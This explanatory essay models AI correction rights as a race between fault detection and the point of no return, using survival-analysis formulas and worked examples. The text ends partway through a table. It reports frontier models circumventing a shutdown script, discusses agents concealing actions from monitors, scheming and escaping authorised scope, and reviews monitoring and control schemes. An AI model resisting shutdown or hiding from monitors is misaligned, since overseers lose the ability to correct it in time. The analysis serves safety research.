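# Competing-risks models of detection time and irreversibility in the correction of AI systems

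## What a correction right is, and the survival terms used to value it

A correction right is the authority and practical ability to stop, modify or roll back an AI system. Much of the research on such rights concerns whether an advanced system would let people use them, while a competing-risks model deals with whether people will find out in time that they need to. In this model, the value of the right depends on which of two random times is shorter, both counted from the moment a fault begins. The first ends when people have noticed the fault and corrected it, the second when correction can no longer avert the main loss. The tools come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long events take to happen, such as deaths in medicine or breakdowns in engineering. No single established paper appears to set out the whole model for AI systems, so anyone using it has to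 assemble it from parts.

A hypothetical case shows the race between detecting an error and losing the ability to reverse it. A wholesaler lets an AI agent maintain its customer accounts. After an update on a Monday, the agent begins to merge the records of customers who share a surname, and each merge overwrites an older record. The firm keeps every nightly backup for fourteen days. In one version, a customer complains on day 4 about somebody else's invoice and a clerk recognises the problem. On day 5 the engineers stop the agent, restore the last clean backup and re-enter a few days of orders. In the other version, the wrong invoices happen to go to customers who pay without checking them, so the clerk doesn't notice until day 17 and the engineers stop the agent on day 18. The agent stops at once in both versions, but in the second the last clean backup expired on day 14 and there is no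 other copy of the old records.

The firm had the same authority and the same working switch in both histories. The fault begins on Monday, which is time zero for both clocks. The detection time D, from onset until an overseer recognises the fault, is 4 days in the first history and 17 in the second. The response delay R, from detection until a correction takes effect, is one day in each. Their sum, the correction time C, is therefore 5 days in the first and 18 in the second. The no-return time N, after which correction cannot avert the main loss, is 14 days in both. Stopping the agent on day 18 still prevents further merges, but it doesn't bring back the records.

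### Corrigibility, in a narrow and a wide sense

The usual word for a system that lets people correct it is "corrigible". Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, apply it to an agent that "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction", and they list four conditions as a minimum:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
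2. It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive the programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as shutdown buttons, when they break, or at least notifies the programmers of the breakage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new subsystems.

They were concerned about future systems that might be able to prevent their own shutdown. They thought the software of 2015 posed no such difficulty, because programmers could stop a system and change it however they liked "when a bug is discovered". In the wholesaler's second history, the only problem is with discovering the bug.

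The list combines two demands that differ once time is taken into account. Non-resistance means that the system does not obstruct correction. It shuts down when asked, does not deceive its overseers and does not tamper with the switch. Active support means that it also reports problems and keeps oversight working. Tolerating shutdown and refraining from deception belong to non-resistance. Assisting the programmers, repairing a broken button and reporting the breakage belong to active support, as does part of the fourth condition, since preserving people's ability to correct a changing system can take work. The wholesaler's agent was non-resistant throughout, since it never hid a merge or delayed a shutdown, but it also never reported anything.

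Later definitions often keep to the narrow sense. The research proposal *Corrigibility in AI systems* uses the word only for agents with no incentive to manipulate, resist or deceive their operators. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, defines corrigible goals as those that allow changes "requested through designated channels", which presupposes that somebody has a reason to request them. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, restates the four conditions and then uses only a condition close to the first, considering agents that shut down on request in specified circumstances, do not try to prevent the request, and otherwise pursue their goals competently.

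Requiring an agent not to cause its own shutdown is in tension with requiring it to report faults honestly. In their formal model, Soares and colleagues require that the agent have no incentive to cause the pressing of its shutdown button, with good reason, since an agent with too much to gain from shutdown might do harm on purpose to provoke it. But an honest report of a fault also makes a press more likely, and an agent that is merely indifferent to the button has no particular reason to send one. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, find this gap in proposed remedies such as "causal indifference", a design that removes the agent's incentive to influence the shutdown instruction but gives it no incentive to inform the human properly. Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown requests, arguing that an agent's encouragement to shut it down may be welcome when its own actions would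 lead to catastrophe.

Researchers disagree about how far existing systems meet even the narrow demand. Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems and announced partway through that the next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models from 2025 (o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4) circumvented the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Instructing the models to comply reduced the rate to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. In a follow-up, a DeepMind team eliminated the resistance in three models by explaining how to shut themselves down. Thorstad considers these results weak evidence about catastrophic cases, because nothing harmful was at stake in the task and most of the trouble came from one model. That seems fair, though it would be a stretch to assume from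 the same evidence that models won't resist shutdown.

Resistance affects the race mainly by lengthening R or making it infinite. Deception can lengthen D as well, while self-reporting may shorten it. Even when the system is fully obedient, a slow overseer can still correct it two weeks too late.

Carey and Everitt come closest to building the overseer into the definition. They call a system "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient, ensures vigilance and is cautious. An obedient system shuts down whenever the human requests it. A system ensures vigilance if the human requests shutdown whenever letting the system proceed has a lower expected value than shutting it down. A system is cautious if shutting it down has a non-negative expected value, so it cannot make itself indispensable. They prove that a system with all three properties has non-negative expected value for the human, but they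 give no such guarantee for obedience alone.

Vigilance, however, depends on the information the human has. On day 10 of the second history, the wholesaler has seen nothing wrong and its best estimate is that the agent does useful work, so it is vigilant by the definition. The theorem still holds, because it concerns an average over all possibilities, including the many deployments without a fault. It does not establish how often a fault becomes irreversible before anyone discovers it. Carey and Everitt count the need for constant supervision as a drawback of their scheme. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) states the general proposition that corrigibility and net human benefit are logically independent, because responsiveness to intervention guarantees nothing about the outcome.

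### What the switch games model

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known formal argument for leaving an off switch usable. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human is U. The robot aims to maximise that value but is uncertain what U is, while the human knows. The robot moves first. It can act directly, bypassing the human; switch itself off, which yields 0; or announce the action and wait, after which the human either lets it proceed or presses the switch.

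A rational human presses the switch exactly when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields U when U is positive and 0 otherwise, while acting directly yields U in every case. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that U is +10 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1. Acting directly is worth 9 − 4 = 5 on average. Waiting is worth 9, because the human presses the switch when U is −40. The robot's incentive to leave the switch usable is the difference, 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this incentive is never negative when the human is rational, and is strictly positive when the robot gives some probability to both signs of U.

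The incentive weakens if the human makes mistakes. The paper's example is an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. In the numerical example, suppose the human recognises a bad action only half the time and otherwise lets it run. Waiting is then worth 9 − 2 = 7, and the incentive falls from 4 to 2.

In the game, then, the human decides before the action starts, having seen the robot's proposal and knowing its value. The game has no period in which the action does unnoticed damage, and no point after which pressing the switch stops being useful. These omissions aren't flaws in a model built to study the robot's incentives, but they mean that the theorem does not distinguish between the wholesaler's two histories.

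Hidden information is a step closer to the problem. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let the human and the AI each see only part of the situation. In one of their examples an assistant has code for deleting files. The human knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code suits:

| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
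|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code yields 0. If the assistant always waits, the human, who cannot see the code type, does best by refusing on version 1.0 and approving on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code. An AI that shares the human's payoff exactly can thus have reason to bypass the switch. Giving the human more information does not reliably prevent this, and Garber and colleagues construct cases in which it makes the AI defer less. Their game still lasts a single time step, so the human never learns what they did not know when deciding.

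*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models a repeated interaction. At each step, the AI chooses to "play" (act on its own) or "ask", while the human simultaneously chooses to "trust" or "oversee". The human can replace the proposed action or shut the system down only when the AI asks and the human oversees. The assumption that the human cannot override an AI that plays is meant for settings where forced intervention is too burdensome or infeasible. Both sides learn from experience. The main theorem shows that if one shared function captures both players' incentives and the human gains nothing merely from being asked, then a switch from asking to playing that benefits the AI cannot harm the human.

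Two experiments support the theory. In a small grid world, a frozen navigation policy encountered lava that was absent from its training, and the players learned to ask and oversee near the lava. Violations fell from about 15 percent to zero within 2,500 training iterations. In simulated office and household tasks with software tools, the AI learned to ask at 99.4 percent of risky steps and 3.9 percent of safe ones. A language model played the human in those tasks, so the result shows that two trained policies can coordinate, but the experiment did not test how real overseers behave.

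Overman and Bayati's model includes time, but it leaves out the period after an action when the harm can still be repaired, which decided the wholesaler's case. In the model, oversight happens just before an action runs, the human in the grid world is assumed to be able to identify danger, and the penalty for an unsafe action arrives immediately. The human has no way to undo an earlier action. A merge of two customer records, by contrast, looks harmless when it happens and can be repaired for only two weeks.

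### One hundred faults, day by day

Survival analysis has terms for this missing part. Imagine 100 faults, each followed from its own onset for up to four days. To keep the table small, suppose correction takes effect on the day of detection, so R is zero.

| Day | Open at start | Detected and corrected | Past no return | Lost from the records at day's end | Detection hazard | Irreversibility hazard |
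|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 70 | 14 | 7 | 9 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 40 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 20 | 4 | 2 | 14 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

A hazard is the rate at which an event occurs now, given that it has not occurred yet. In a daily table, it is the fraction of open faults that undergo the event that day. On day 3, the overseers detected 8 of the 40 faults still open and 4 became irreversible, so the detection hazard (λ) is 0.20 and the hazard of irreversibility (μ) is 0.10. Detections drop from 20 on the first day to 4 on the last because fewer faults remain to be found, not because the overseers get worse at finding them.

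The survival function gives the probability that an event has not happened by a given time. Here the event is either correction or the point of no return, whichever comes first. After one day, 70 of 100 faults are still open, so the function is 0.70. After two days, it is 0.49.

Nine faults dropped out of the records at the end of day 2, perhaps because the customers ended their contracts and the logs stopped. This is called censoring, which means that observation ends before the event of interest is seen. Only 28 faults are visibly open after the events of day 3, but an estimate of 28 percent would wrongly treat the nine missing faults as settled. Multiplying the daily chances of staying open, 0.70 × 0.70 × 0.70, gives a better estimate of 0.34. This assumes that the missing faults are much like the ones that remain, which is doubtful if operators tend to retire the deployments that are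 going badly. The last 14 faults are also censored, because the records stop after day 4. Some of them may be faults that the available oversight would never find, but we cannot tell how many from four days of data.

Competing risks are events where whichever occurs first prevents the others or makes them irrelevant. A timely correction prevents the point of no return. The point of no return does not prevent detection, as the clerk found on day 17, but it makes detection irrelevant to the main loss. With a detection hazard of 0.20 a day, the chance of detection within four days would be 1 − 0.80⁴, or 59 percent, if no fault ever became irreversible. Treating the 23 faults that passed the point of no return as if they had merely dropped out of the records would wrongly give this figure as the estimate.

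The appropriate quantity is the cumulative incidence, the probability that a particular event happens by a given time and before any competing event. For detection, each day adds the chance that a fault is still open when the day begins, multiplied by that day's detection hazard. Over four days this gives 0.20 × (1 + 0.70 + 0.49 + 0.343), or about 51 percent. The same sum for irreversibility gives about 25 percent, and the remaining 24 percent of faults are still open. An overseer who reported the 59 percent would be counting corrections that could no longer happen.

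All 100 faults occurred under a correction right, including those that passed the point of no return. The right's value to the people relying on it depends on the timely-correction probability W, the chance that C is smaller than N once a fault has begun. Having an obedient system and a working switch does not determine W. The question is for which pairs of random times C and N the right protects anyone.

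## Defining the events and computing what the right is worth

Both times were easy to establish for the wholesaler because the fault began with a Monday update and the backups had a fixed expiry date. Few faults have such clear dates. Before comparing C with N, an analyst has to decide when the clocks start, what unit they run in and which events stop them.

### Starting the clocks

C and N are both measured from fault onset, the moment when a harmful defect or course of action begins. The deployment date is easier to find in the records, but measuring from it adds the same number of days to both times. This leaves their order unchanged but makes them correlated, because a fault that begins late makes both long. An analyst who estimates the two distributions separately and then combines them as if they were independent will therefore get the wrong W. Measuring from the first visible harm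 excludes every fault that overseers caught before it hurt anybody, and those are the cases in which the right worked best.

For coding agents, *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) sets time zero at the "divergence point", the first step at which an agent departs from its authorised task in a way that causes or risks harm. The researchers knew this point because they generated their runs in pairs, one that stays on task and one that goes wrong at a known step. Operators of a real system have no such pairs and must reconstruct the onset from logs.

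Some faults have no single first step. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) analyses a coding agent inside a generic AI company and describes how its safeguards could gradually weaken. Permission exceptions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that never caught anything, and the volume of code grows while the number of reviewers doesn't. Each adjustment is reasonable at the time. The onset of the fault therefore has to be defined by convention, for example as the first day on which reviewers examine fewer changes than the written policy requires.

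The same question arises on a smaller scale when harmful code arrives in pieces. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, consider exploits spread over two to five pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code), where no single change contains the harmful behaviour. The clocks start with the first piece because the harmful course of action begins there, even though nobody could have recognised the exploit from that piece alone.

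The unit of exposure can be days, attempts at a task, steps, pull requests or tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes), as long as both clocks use the same one. Damage often grows with the agent's activity, while oversight follows the working week. If an agent makes 300 changes a day and the system can undo the latest 3,000, a bad change stays reversible for ten days. If the agent speeds up to 600 changes a day, N falls to five days, while D stays the same for a clerk who reads complaints on Fridays. Counted in changes, N is still 3,000 and D has doubled. Both descriptions give the same W, but an analyst who took D from a calendar and N from an action log would miss the deterioration.

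### Detection and the point of no return

Detection happens when an overseer recognises the fault, so an unread alarm or unexamined evidence in a log doesn't count. Carlucci and colleagues point out that Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their monitoring of internal agents as offline, with reviews after a session has ended. A monitor's risk score may therefore reach the reviewers after they have merged the agent's code. D includes the delay before the reviewers see the score.

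D also depends on who the overseer is. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, records a case in which an OpenAI agent reached an Australian government statistics portal on 18 June 2026. The developer detected the event on 11 August and disclosed it on 24 September. For the developer, D was 54 days. If the repair had depended on someone who learned of the event only from the disclosure, D would have been 98 days.

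An alarm can also come too early. Felicia and colleagues give a monitor no credit for flagging a run before the divergence point, because there is nothing to detect yet. Such a flag is a false alarm, and the loss it causes belongs in the value calculation below, not in the distribution of D.

Their main measure, the early intervention rate, comes close to W. It is the share of detected rogue runs that the monitor flags within k steps of the divergence point. Multiplying it by the monitor's recall (the share of all rogue runs that it flags at any point) gives the share of all rogue runs flagged within k steps. If a monitor flags 80 of 100 rogue runs, 40 of them within k steps, the early intervention rate is 0.5, the recall is 0.8 and the product is 0.4. The product would equal W if every fault became irreversible just after step k and correction immediately followed the flag.

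The default window of three steps, however, is based on the time an operator or an automated switch typically needs to halt an agent, so it is a plausible value for R but a poor one for N. An agent that deletes a database with no backup reaches the point of no return in the step where it goes wrong, whereas a hidden scheduled job may do nothing for weeks.

N depends on which loss counts as the main one. For the wholesaler, the main loss was the old customer records, so N was 14 days. If the firm had cared most about keeping customers from seeing each other's invoices, N would have ended when the first wrong invoice went out. N also depends on what means of repair are available. A second backup on a 60-day cycle would have moved the point of no return from day 14 to day 60 and made a correction on day 18 timely, even if nobody had noticed the fault any sooner.

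Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that if an assessment finds no recovery from civilisational collapse by some date, it should report exactly that. They argue that a claim of irreversibility also needs an explanation of why the routes to restoration have closed. The same standard suits small faults. An expired backup would explain why lost data cannot be restored, whereas a report that engineers had not restored the data by March describes only their progress.

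### From detection to a correction that takes effect

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a sequence in which people detect a danger, understand it, decide what to do and intervene. The last three stages make up the response delay R. The stages can overlap, and an automatic limit or a precautionary shutdown can come before anyone understands the problem.

In their account, a reviewer needs good evidence, enough time to weigh it, the authority to intervene and a means of changing the outcome to be effective. Lack of evidence mostly lengthens the first stage of R, lack of authority mostly lengthens the second, and R never ends if the reviewer has no means of changing the outcome.

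In their hazard analysis, Carlucci and colleagues treat a shutdown command that arrives too late as an unsafe action, and they distinguish two of its causes. In the first, the signal exists but reaches the controller late or not at all, which lengthens D. In the second, the controller correctly sees the need to act, but the organisation's decision procedure takes too long. This lengthens R, and a better monitor would not shorten it.

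R ends when the correction protects against the main loss, which can be well after the agent has stopped. Barrett and colleagues work through a safety case for a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose coding agent writes software for robots that work alongside people. If reviewers confirm that the agent is scheming (covertly pursuing aims of its own), the company suspends it. The agent's earlier code may still be in the next build, so the company also traces everything the agent has contributed since the last verified version and removes it from every build until somebody has rechecked it. If the main loss is an injury, R ends when that code has been removed, not when the agent is suspended.

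The safety case proposes a drill to measure this. The company would trigger a real alarm, carry out the take-down, and record how long the suspension took, whether the quarantine caught everything, and how often the alarm fires when nothing is wrong. RobotCorp's plan also delays the point of no return by requiring all code to pass review before it can reach a robot. This can be easier than getting people to respond faster.

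### When detection comes too late

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of competing risks. In the classic kind, each event prevents the others, as *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* explains. In the semi-competing kind, only one of two events prevents the other. *A New Parametric Accelerated Failure Time Model for Semi‐Competing Risks Data* gives the standard example of disease and death. A person who dies can no longer develop the disease, but a person who develops it can still die, so a study may observe both events.

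In the correction of AI systems, an effective correction takes the place of death in that example, and passing the point of no return takes the place of the disease. Detection alone prevents nothing, which leaves three possible orders. The wholesaler's case illustrates them, with a slower response added in the second row:

| Order of events | Detected | Corrected | No return | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
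| Detection, correction | Day 4 | Day 5 | Would have been day 14 | Averted |
| Detection, no return, correction | Day 12 | Day 17 | Day 14 | Suffered |
| No return, detection, correction | Day 17 | Day 18 | Day 14 | Suffered |

In the second row, the overseers found the fault two days before the records became unrecoverable. An organisation that reports only its detection times would count this as a success.

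The first row includes a time for an event that did not happen. N has a definite value there because the backups would have expired on day 14, but for many faults that are fixed in time, nobody will ever know when they would have become irreversible. *The versatility of multi-state models for the analysis of longitudinal data* supports an older argument by Prentice and colleagues that analysts should not base models on such hypothetical times. It recommends describing the states a case passes through and the rates at which it moves between them. A fault is first undetected and reversible, then perhaps detected and reversible, and finally either corrected in time or irreversible. All these rates concern events that someone can in principle observe. C and N are still convenient notation for deriving W, but their joint distribution involves assumptions that nobody can check using data on first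 events.

### The probability of a timely correction

Let f_C(t) be the probability density of the correction time and S_N(t) the probability that N is longer than t. A correction that takes effect at time t is timely if the fault is still reversible at that moment. If C and N are independent, multiplying the two and adding up over all possible times gives

W = P(C < N) = ∫₀^∞ f_C(t) · S_N(t) dt.

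With a fixed response delay r, overseers who detect a fault at time t correct it at t + r. In terms of the density of the detection time, f_D, the formula becomes

W = ∫₀^∞ f_D(t) · S_N(t + r) dt.

The simplest case has two constant hazards, λ for detection and μ for irreversibility. The average detection time is then 1/λ and the average no-return time 1/μ. The density of D is λ·exp(−λt), and the probability that a fault is still reversible at time t is exp(−μt). Substituting these gives

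W = ∫₀^∞ λ·exp(−λt) · exp(−μ(t + r)) dt = exp(−μr) · ∫₀^∞ λ·exp(−(λ + μ)t) dt = [λ/(λ + μ)] · exp(−μr).

The first factor is the probability that detection comes before the point of no return. The second is the probability that a fault still reversible at detection stays reversible throughout the response. This second probability doesn't depend on when detection happened, because under a constant hazard a fault that has stayed reversible for a month is no more likely to become irreversible over the next day than one that began this morning.

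Suppose D averages 10 days and N averages 30 days. Then λ is 0.1 per day, μ is 1/30 per day, and the first factor is 0.1/0.1333, or 0.75. If overseers respond instantly, three in four faults are corrected in time. A response delay of 5 days multiplies the 0.75 by exp(−5/30), or about 0.85, which lowers W to about 0.63.

More than a third of faults become irreversible before the overseers correct them, even though correction takes 15 days on average and the point of no return arrives after 30. Comparing the averages understates the risk because, with a constant hazard, many faults become irreversible long before the average. About 15 percent do so within the first five days, and faster monitoring could not save those without a faster response.

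Taking one day off the response delay raises W from 0.635 to 0.656, while taking one day off the average detection time raises it to 0.651. The difference is small here, but in this model a day off the response delay always helps more, whatever numbers are chosen. A shorter response delay gives every detected fault the same extra day, whereas a lower average detection time shortens the longest searches most, and many of those faults are already irreversible. To bring W back to 0.75 through faster detection alone, the overseers would have to cut the average detection time from 10 days to 3.9.

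The formula also gives the effect of a faster agent. If the agent does everything twice as fast and the damage speeds up equally, N averages 15 days, and W drops from 0.63 to 0.43 with the same overseers.

Real response delays vary. Let understanding take 1.5 days on average, deciding 2.5 days and intervening 1 day, each with its own constant hazard and independent of the others. Every stage then becomes a separate race against the point of no return, and W is the product of the chances of winning them:

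W = (30/40) · (30/31.5) · (30/32.5) · (30/31) ≈ 0.64.

This is slightly higher than the value for a fixed delay of five days, because quick responses gain a little more than slow ones lose. The product also shows that deciding takes the largest share of the response time in this example, and a manager can shorten it by settling in advance who may stop the agent without asking anyone.

If the available oversight would never find a fraction u of the faults, these formulas apply only to the rest. The overall W is then (1 − u) times the result, so it cannot exceed 1 − u. With u at 0.2, the 0.63 becomes 0.51.

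Constant hazards simplify the algebra, but they are an idealisation. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes Toby Ord's revised view that AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard of failing as a task goes on, and there is no obvious reason to expect the hazards of detection or irreversibility to be constant either.

### What the right is worth

W measures how often the right works once a fault has begun. We can find what the right is worth by comparing two deployments over the same period that are alike except that people can correct only one of them.

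With probability p, a fault occurs. Without the right, the operator suffers the main loss B. With it, a timely correction averts that loss with probability W, which contributes pWB on average. With probability 1 − p there is no fault, but the overseers may think there is one. Let f be the probability that they make a mistaken correction in that case and c its cost, for example the orders lost while a healthy system is down. Finally, holding the right costs k whether or not anyone uses it, because somebody has to pay for monitoring, backups and staff who could take over. The value of the right is therefore

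V = pWB − (1 − p)fc − k.

For example, suppose that p = 0.1, B = 1,000, f = 0.2, c = 20 and k = 10, with amounts in any currency. Mistaken corrections then cost 0.9 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.6 on average, so V = 100W − 13.6. The right is worth 36.4 at W = 0.5 and breaks even at W = 0.136. Below that, it costs the operator more than it returns.

At the W of 0.635 from the worked example, V is about 50. An instant response would raise W to 0.75 and V to 61.4. The operator loses 11.5 to the five-day delay, more than the total cost of holding the right.

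The general break-even point is W = [(1 − p)fc + k]/(pB), which rises steeply as faults become rarer. With p at 0.01 and the other values unchanged, V = 10W − 13.96, which is negative even if every correction arrives in time (W = 1). In that case, the loss B would have to exceed 1,396 for the correction right to be worth having. People who favour such rights for advanced AI usually have far larger losses in mind, so the weak point in their calculation is more likely to be W than B.

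The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues is the special case with no mistaken corrections and no holding cost. In the example with a one-in-ten chance of an action worth −40, if the human always recognises the bad action, W = 1 and V = 0.1 × 40 = 4. If the human recognises it half the time, W = 0.5 and V = 2. These values of V equal the robot's incentives to leave the switch usable in the two versions of that example. In the game, W depends only on the human's judgement, but here it also depends on how long that judgement takes.

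V measures the value of the right, not of the deployment. If p rises from 0.1 to 0.4 while W stays at 0.5, V rises from 36.4 to 187.6 because the right prevents more expected loss. But the expected loss that remains even with the right, p(1 − W)B, also rises, from 50 to 200. A high V can therefore be a reason both to insist on the right and not to deploy the system.

The inputs also depend on one another. Overseers who react to weaker signals detect faults sooner, which raises W, but make more mistaken corrections, which raises f.

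### Partial recovery

So far we have assumed that a correction averts either the whole loss or none of it. Sienicki and Sienicki note that stopping the source of a problem may prevent further damage while leaving the earlier consequences in place. At RobotCorp, suspending the agent stops it from writing more code but leaves its code in the robots already sold. Barrett and colleagues address this with an audit of every shipped version that contains the agent's work, a recall if the audit fails, and physical limits on the robots that no software can override. They count whatever gets past all of these as residual risk.

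The model can allow for partial recovery by replacing W with the expected share of the loss that correction averts. If φ(t) is the share still recoverable when a correction takes effect at time t, the first term of V becomes pB times the average of φ(C). The all-or-nothing model is the case in which φ is 1 before the point of no return and 0 after it.

Suppose instead that there is no sharp point of no return and the recoverable share shrinks at a constant rate, φ(t) = exp(−μt). The average of exp(−μC) is [λ/(λ + μ)] · exp(−μr), the same expression as before. The 0.63 in the worked example can therefore mean that 63 percent of faults cost nothing and 37 percent cost the full 1,000, or that almost every fault costs something and the average cost is about 365. V is the same in both cases because it uses only averages. The difference matters to a firm that a single loss of 1,000 would bankrupt,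 and it matters even more for losses that threaten more than one firm.

A late correction can also avert a fixed share of the loss. If that share is a fifth, and the overseers eventually correct every fault, then V = 80W + 6.4 with the numbers above. The right is then worth 46.4 at W = 0.5 and 6.4 even at W = 0. Operators who can count on some late recovery therefore have a reason to hold the right even if they usually correct faults too late, although a late correction does not avert the other four fifths of the loss.

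### Overseers who detect but do not act

A correction also fails if people notice the fault and leave the system running. Carlucci and colleagues found that the published safety frameworks and laws they examined provide for an authority to pause or restrict an AI system but don't name anyone to exercise it. They also found a named role with the power to expand a deployment, but none with the power to contract it. They note that such people may exist inside the companies. Even so, an engineer who sees a fault needs to know whom to contact.

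An organisation's reluctance to switch a system off can have the same effect as lacking the authority to do so. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an organisation can keep both the legal authority and the physical means to switch a system off while finding it ever harder to do so, because it has no workable alternative. Fallback systems and staff who still know the old procedure are part of k, but they can make up for it by making interruption less disruptive and the decision to stop less painful.

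Let α be the probability that overseers who believe they have found a fault go on to correct it. If the same reluctance applies to false alarms, the value becomes

V = α · [pWB − (1 − p)fc] − k.

With W at 0.635, an α of 0.8 lowers V from about 50 to 38, and V turns negative when α falls below about 0.17. An organisation would be unwise to estimate α from drills or minor incidents, because α for serious faults could be well below the average. Stopping a system is most disruptive when the organisation depends on it most, and faults in those deployments often do the greatest damage.

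### Competing endings, attempt by attempt

The calculation so far starts from a fault and takes p as given. Bouke's model begins earlier, when an agent starts work on a task, and it counts attempts instead of days. An execution (one run of the agent on the task) continues until it ends or uses up a budget of K attempts. There are four ways for it to end, each with its own hazard per attempt:

- completion (s), in which the agent finishes the task within its authorised scope;
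- a safe stop (g), in which the agent declares the task infeasible or hands it to a human, and takes no further action;
- escape (e), in which an action has an effect outside the authorised scope;
- termination (d), in which an external monitor stops the run.

A blocked attempt to leave the scope does not end the run. Bouke therefore writes the escape hazard as a product, e = a·b, where a is the probability that the agent makes an out-of-scope attempt and b is the probability that the attempt takes effect. Training and instructions mainly change a, while isolation and permissions mainly change b. The separation is imperfect, because what an agent tries depends partly on what it has been able to do before.

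Let h = s + g + e + d be the total hazard of ending. The cumulative incidence of escape within K attempts is

F_E(K) = Σ e_t · (1 − h_1)(1 − h_2)…(1 − h_{t−1}), summed over t = 1 to K.

This is the sum that gave 25 percent for irreversibility in the table of 100 faults, with attempts in place of days. With constant hazards it simplifies to

F_E(K) = (e/h) · [1 − (1 − h)^K].

As the budget grows without bound, the probability of escape approaches e/h, escape's share of the total hazard. An impossible task has s = 0, so the limit becomes e/(e + g + d). Escape is then certain in the long run only if the agent never stops safely and no monitor terminates it.

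The share alone does not determine the risk at a finite budget. Bouke compares two agents with no safe stops and no monitor, each as likely to escape as to complete the task at any attempt. Both hazards are 0.01 for the first agent and 0.10 for the second. Each agent's long-run probability of escape is 0.5. After ten attempts, the first has escaped with probability 0.092 in Bouke's figures (the formula gives 0.0915) and the second with probability 0.446, because most of the first agent's runs are still unfinished. An evaluation that cut both agents off at ten attempts and reported only the escape rates would suggest that they differ in their tendency to escape rather than complete the task, when they differ mainly in how quickly their runs end.

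The formula can also run backwards, from a tolerable risk to a budget. If an operator accepts an escape probability of at most ε, and ε is smaller than e/h, the largest permissible budget is

K_max = ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down.

If ε is at least e/h, the risk of escape stays within the tolerance for any finite budget. For ε = 0.05, the slow agent may make five attempts, but the fast one may make none because its first attempt carries a risk of 0.10. Adding safe stops with g = 0.08 reduces the slow agent's risk mostly in long runs. It raises the budget only from five attempts to six, but cuts the long-run probability of escape from 0.5 to 0.1. Bouke stresses that the bound holds only if the hazards stay constant and do not depend on the budget. These conditions may fail if an agent knows how many attempts it has left.

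Running many agents raises the risk quickly. If 20 copies of the slow agent work independently with ten attempts each, the probability that at least one escapes is 1 − (1 − 0.0915)²⁰, or about 0.85. If the copies tend to fail together, the probability can be as low as the 0.09 of a single agent.

Bouke's model and the race between C and N overlap in one special case, when termination and escape are the only possible endings. The long-run probability that termination comes first is then d/(d + e), which has the same form as λ/(λ + μ). With d = 0.1 and e = 1/30, it is again 0.75.

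In general, though, an escape is a better candidate for fault onset than for the point of no return. The model treats escape as final and does not follow what happens afterwards, so it cannot represent a fortnight in which backups are still usable. The two models fit together in sequence, with F_E(K) giving p, the probability that an out-of-scope effect occurs at all, and W covering the time after it.

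The same distinction explains why a monitor that only observes is not a competing event. An event competes with escape only if it removes the run from the set of runs that can still escape. Suppose the slow agent has a monitor that notices something wrong at 8 percent of attempts. If the monitor terminates the run each time, d is 0.08, the probability of escape within ten attempts falls from 0.091 to 0.065, and the long-run limit falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If it only logs the problem, the run continues with the same hazard of escape at the next attempt, and the long-run limit stays at 0.5.

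An agent that hides its actions from a monitor with the power to terminate lowers d and escapes more often. If the monitor only observes, concealment leaves the escape probability unchanged but removes escapes and blocked attempts from the record, so estimates of e and a come out too low. An operator could then mistake an agent that hides better for a safer one. A log entry reduces escapes only once somebody reads it and stops the run. That stop enters the model at the attempt where it takes effect, after both D and R have elapsed.

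## Which distribution shapes make the right worthless or decisive

With constant hazards and an instant response, W depends only on the two average times, and it was 0.75 for averages of 10 and 30 days. Distributions with other shapes but the same two averages can give almost any W between 0 and 1. To isolate the effect of shape, suppose that correction takes effect on detection, so C equals D, and that C and N are independent. They won't be independent if one cause drives both.

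### Why a slow average can still win

If N has a constant hazard μ, a correction at time t is timely with probability exp(−μt). Averaging over all correction times gives

W = E[exp(−μC)].

This curve falls steeply at first and then flattens. If N averages 30 days, two faults that overseers would both correct on day 30 each have a 0.37 chance of being corrected in time. Moving one correction to day 20 raises its chance to 0.51, and moving the other to day 40 lowers its chance to 0.26. The average correction time is still 30 days, but the first fault's chance has risen by 0.15 while the second's has fallen by only 0.10.

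By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function (one that curves upwards, as this one does) is at least the function's value at the average. W is therefore never below exp(−μE[C]), the value for a correction time that doesn't vary. The same reasoning covers any change that moves probability outwards from the middle and keeps the mean fixed. Such a change cannot lower W. These three detection patterns all average 30 days, as does N:

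| Detection pattern | W |
|---|---|
| Every fault on day 30 | 0.37 |
| Constant detection hazard | 0.50 |
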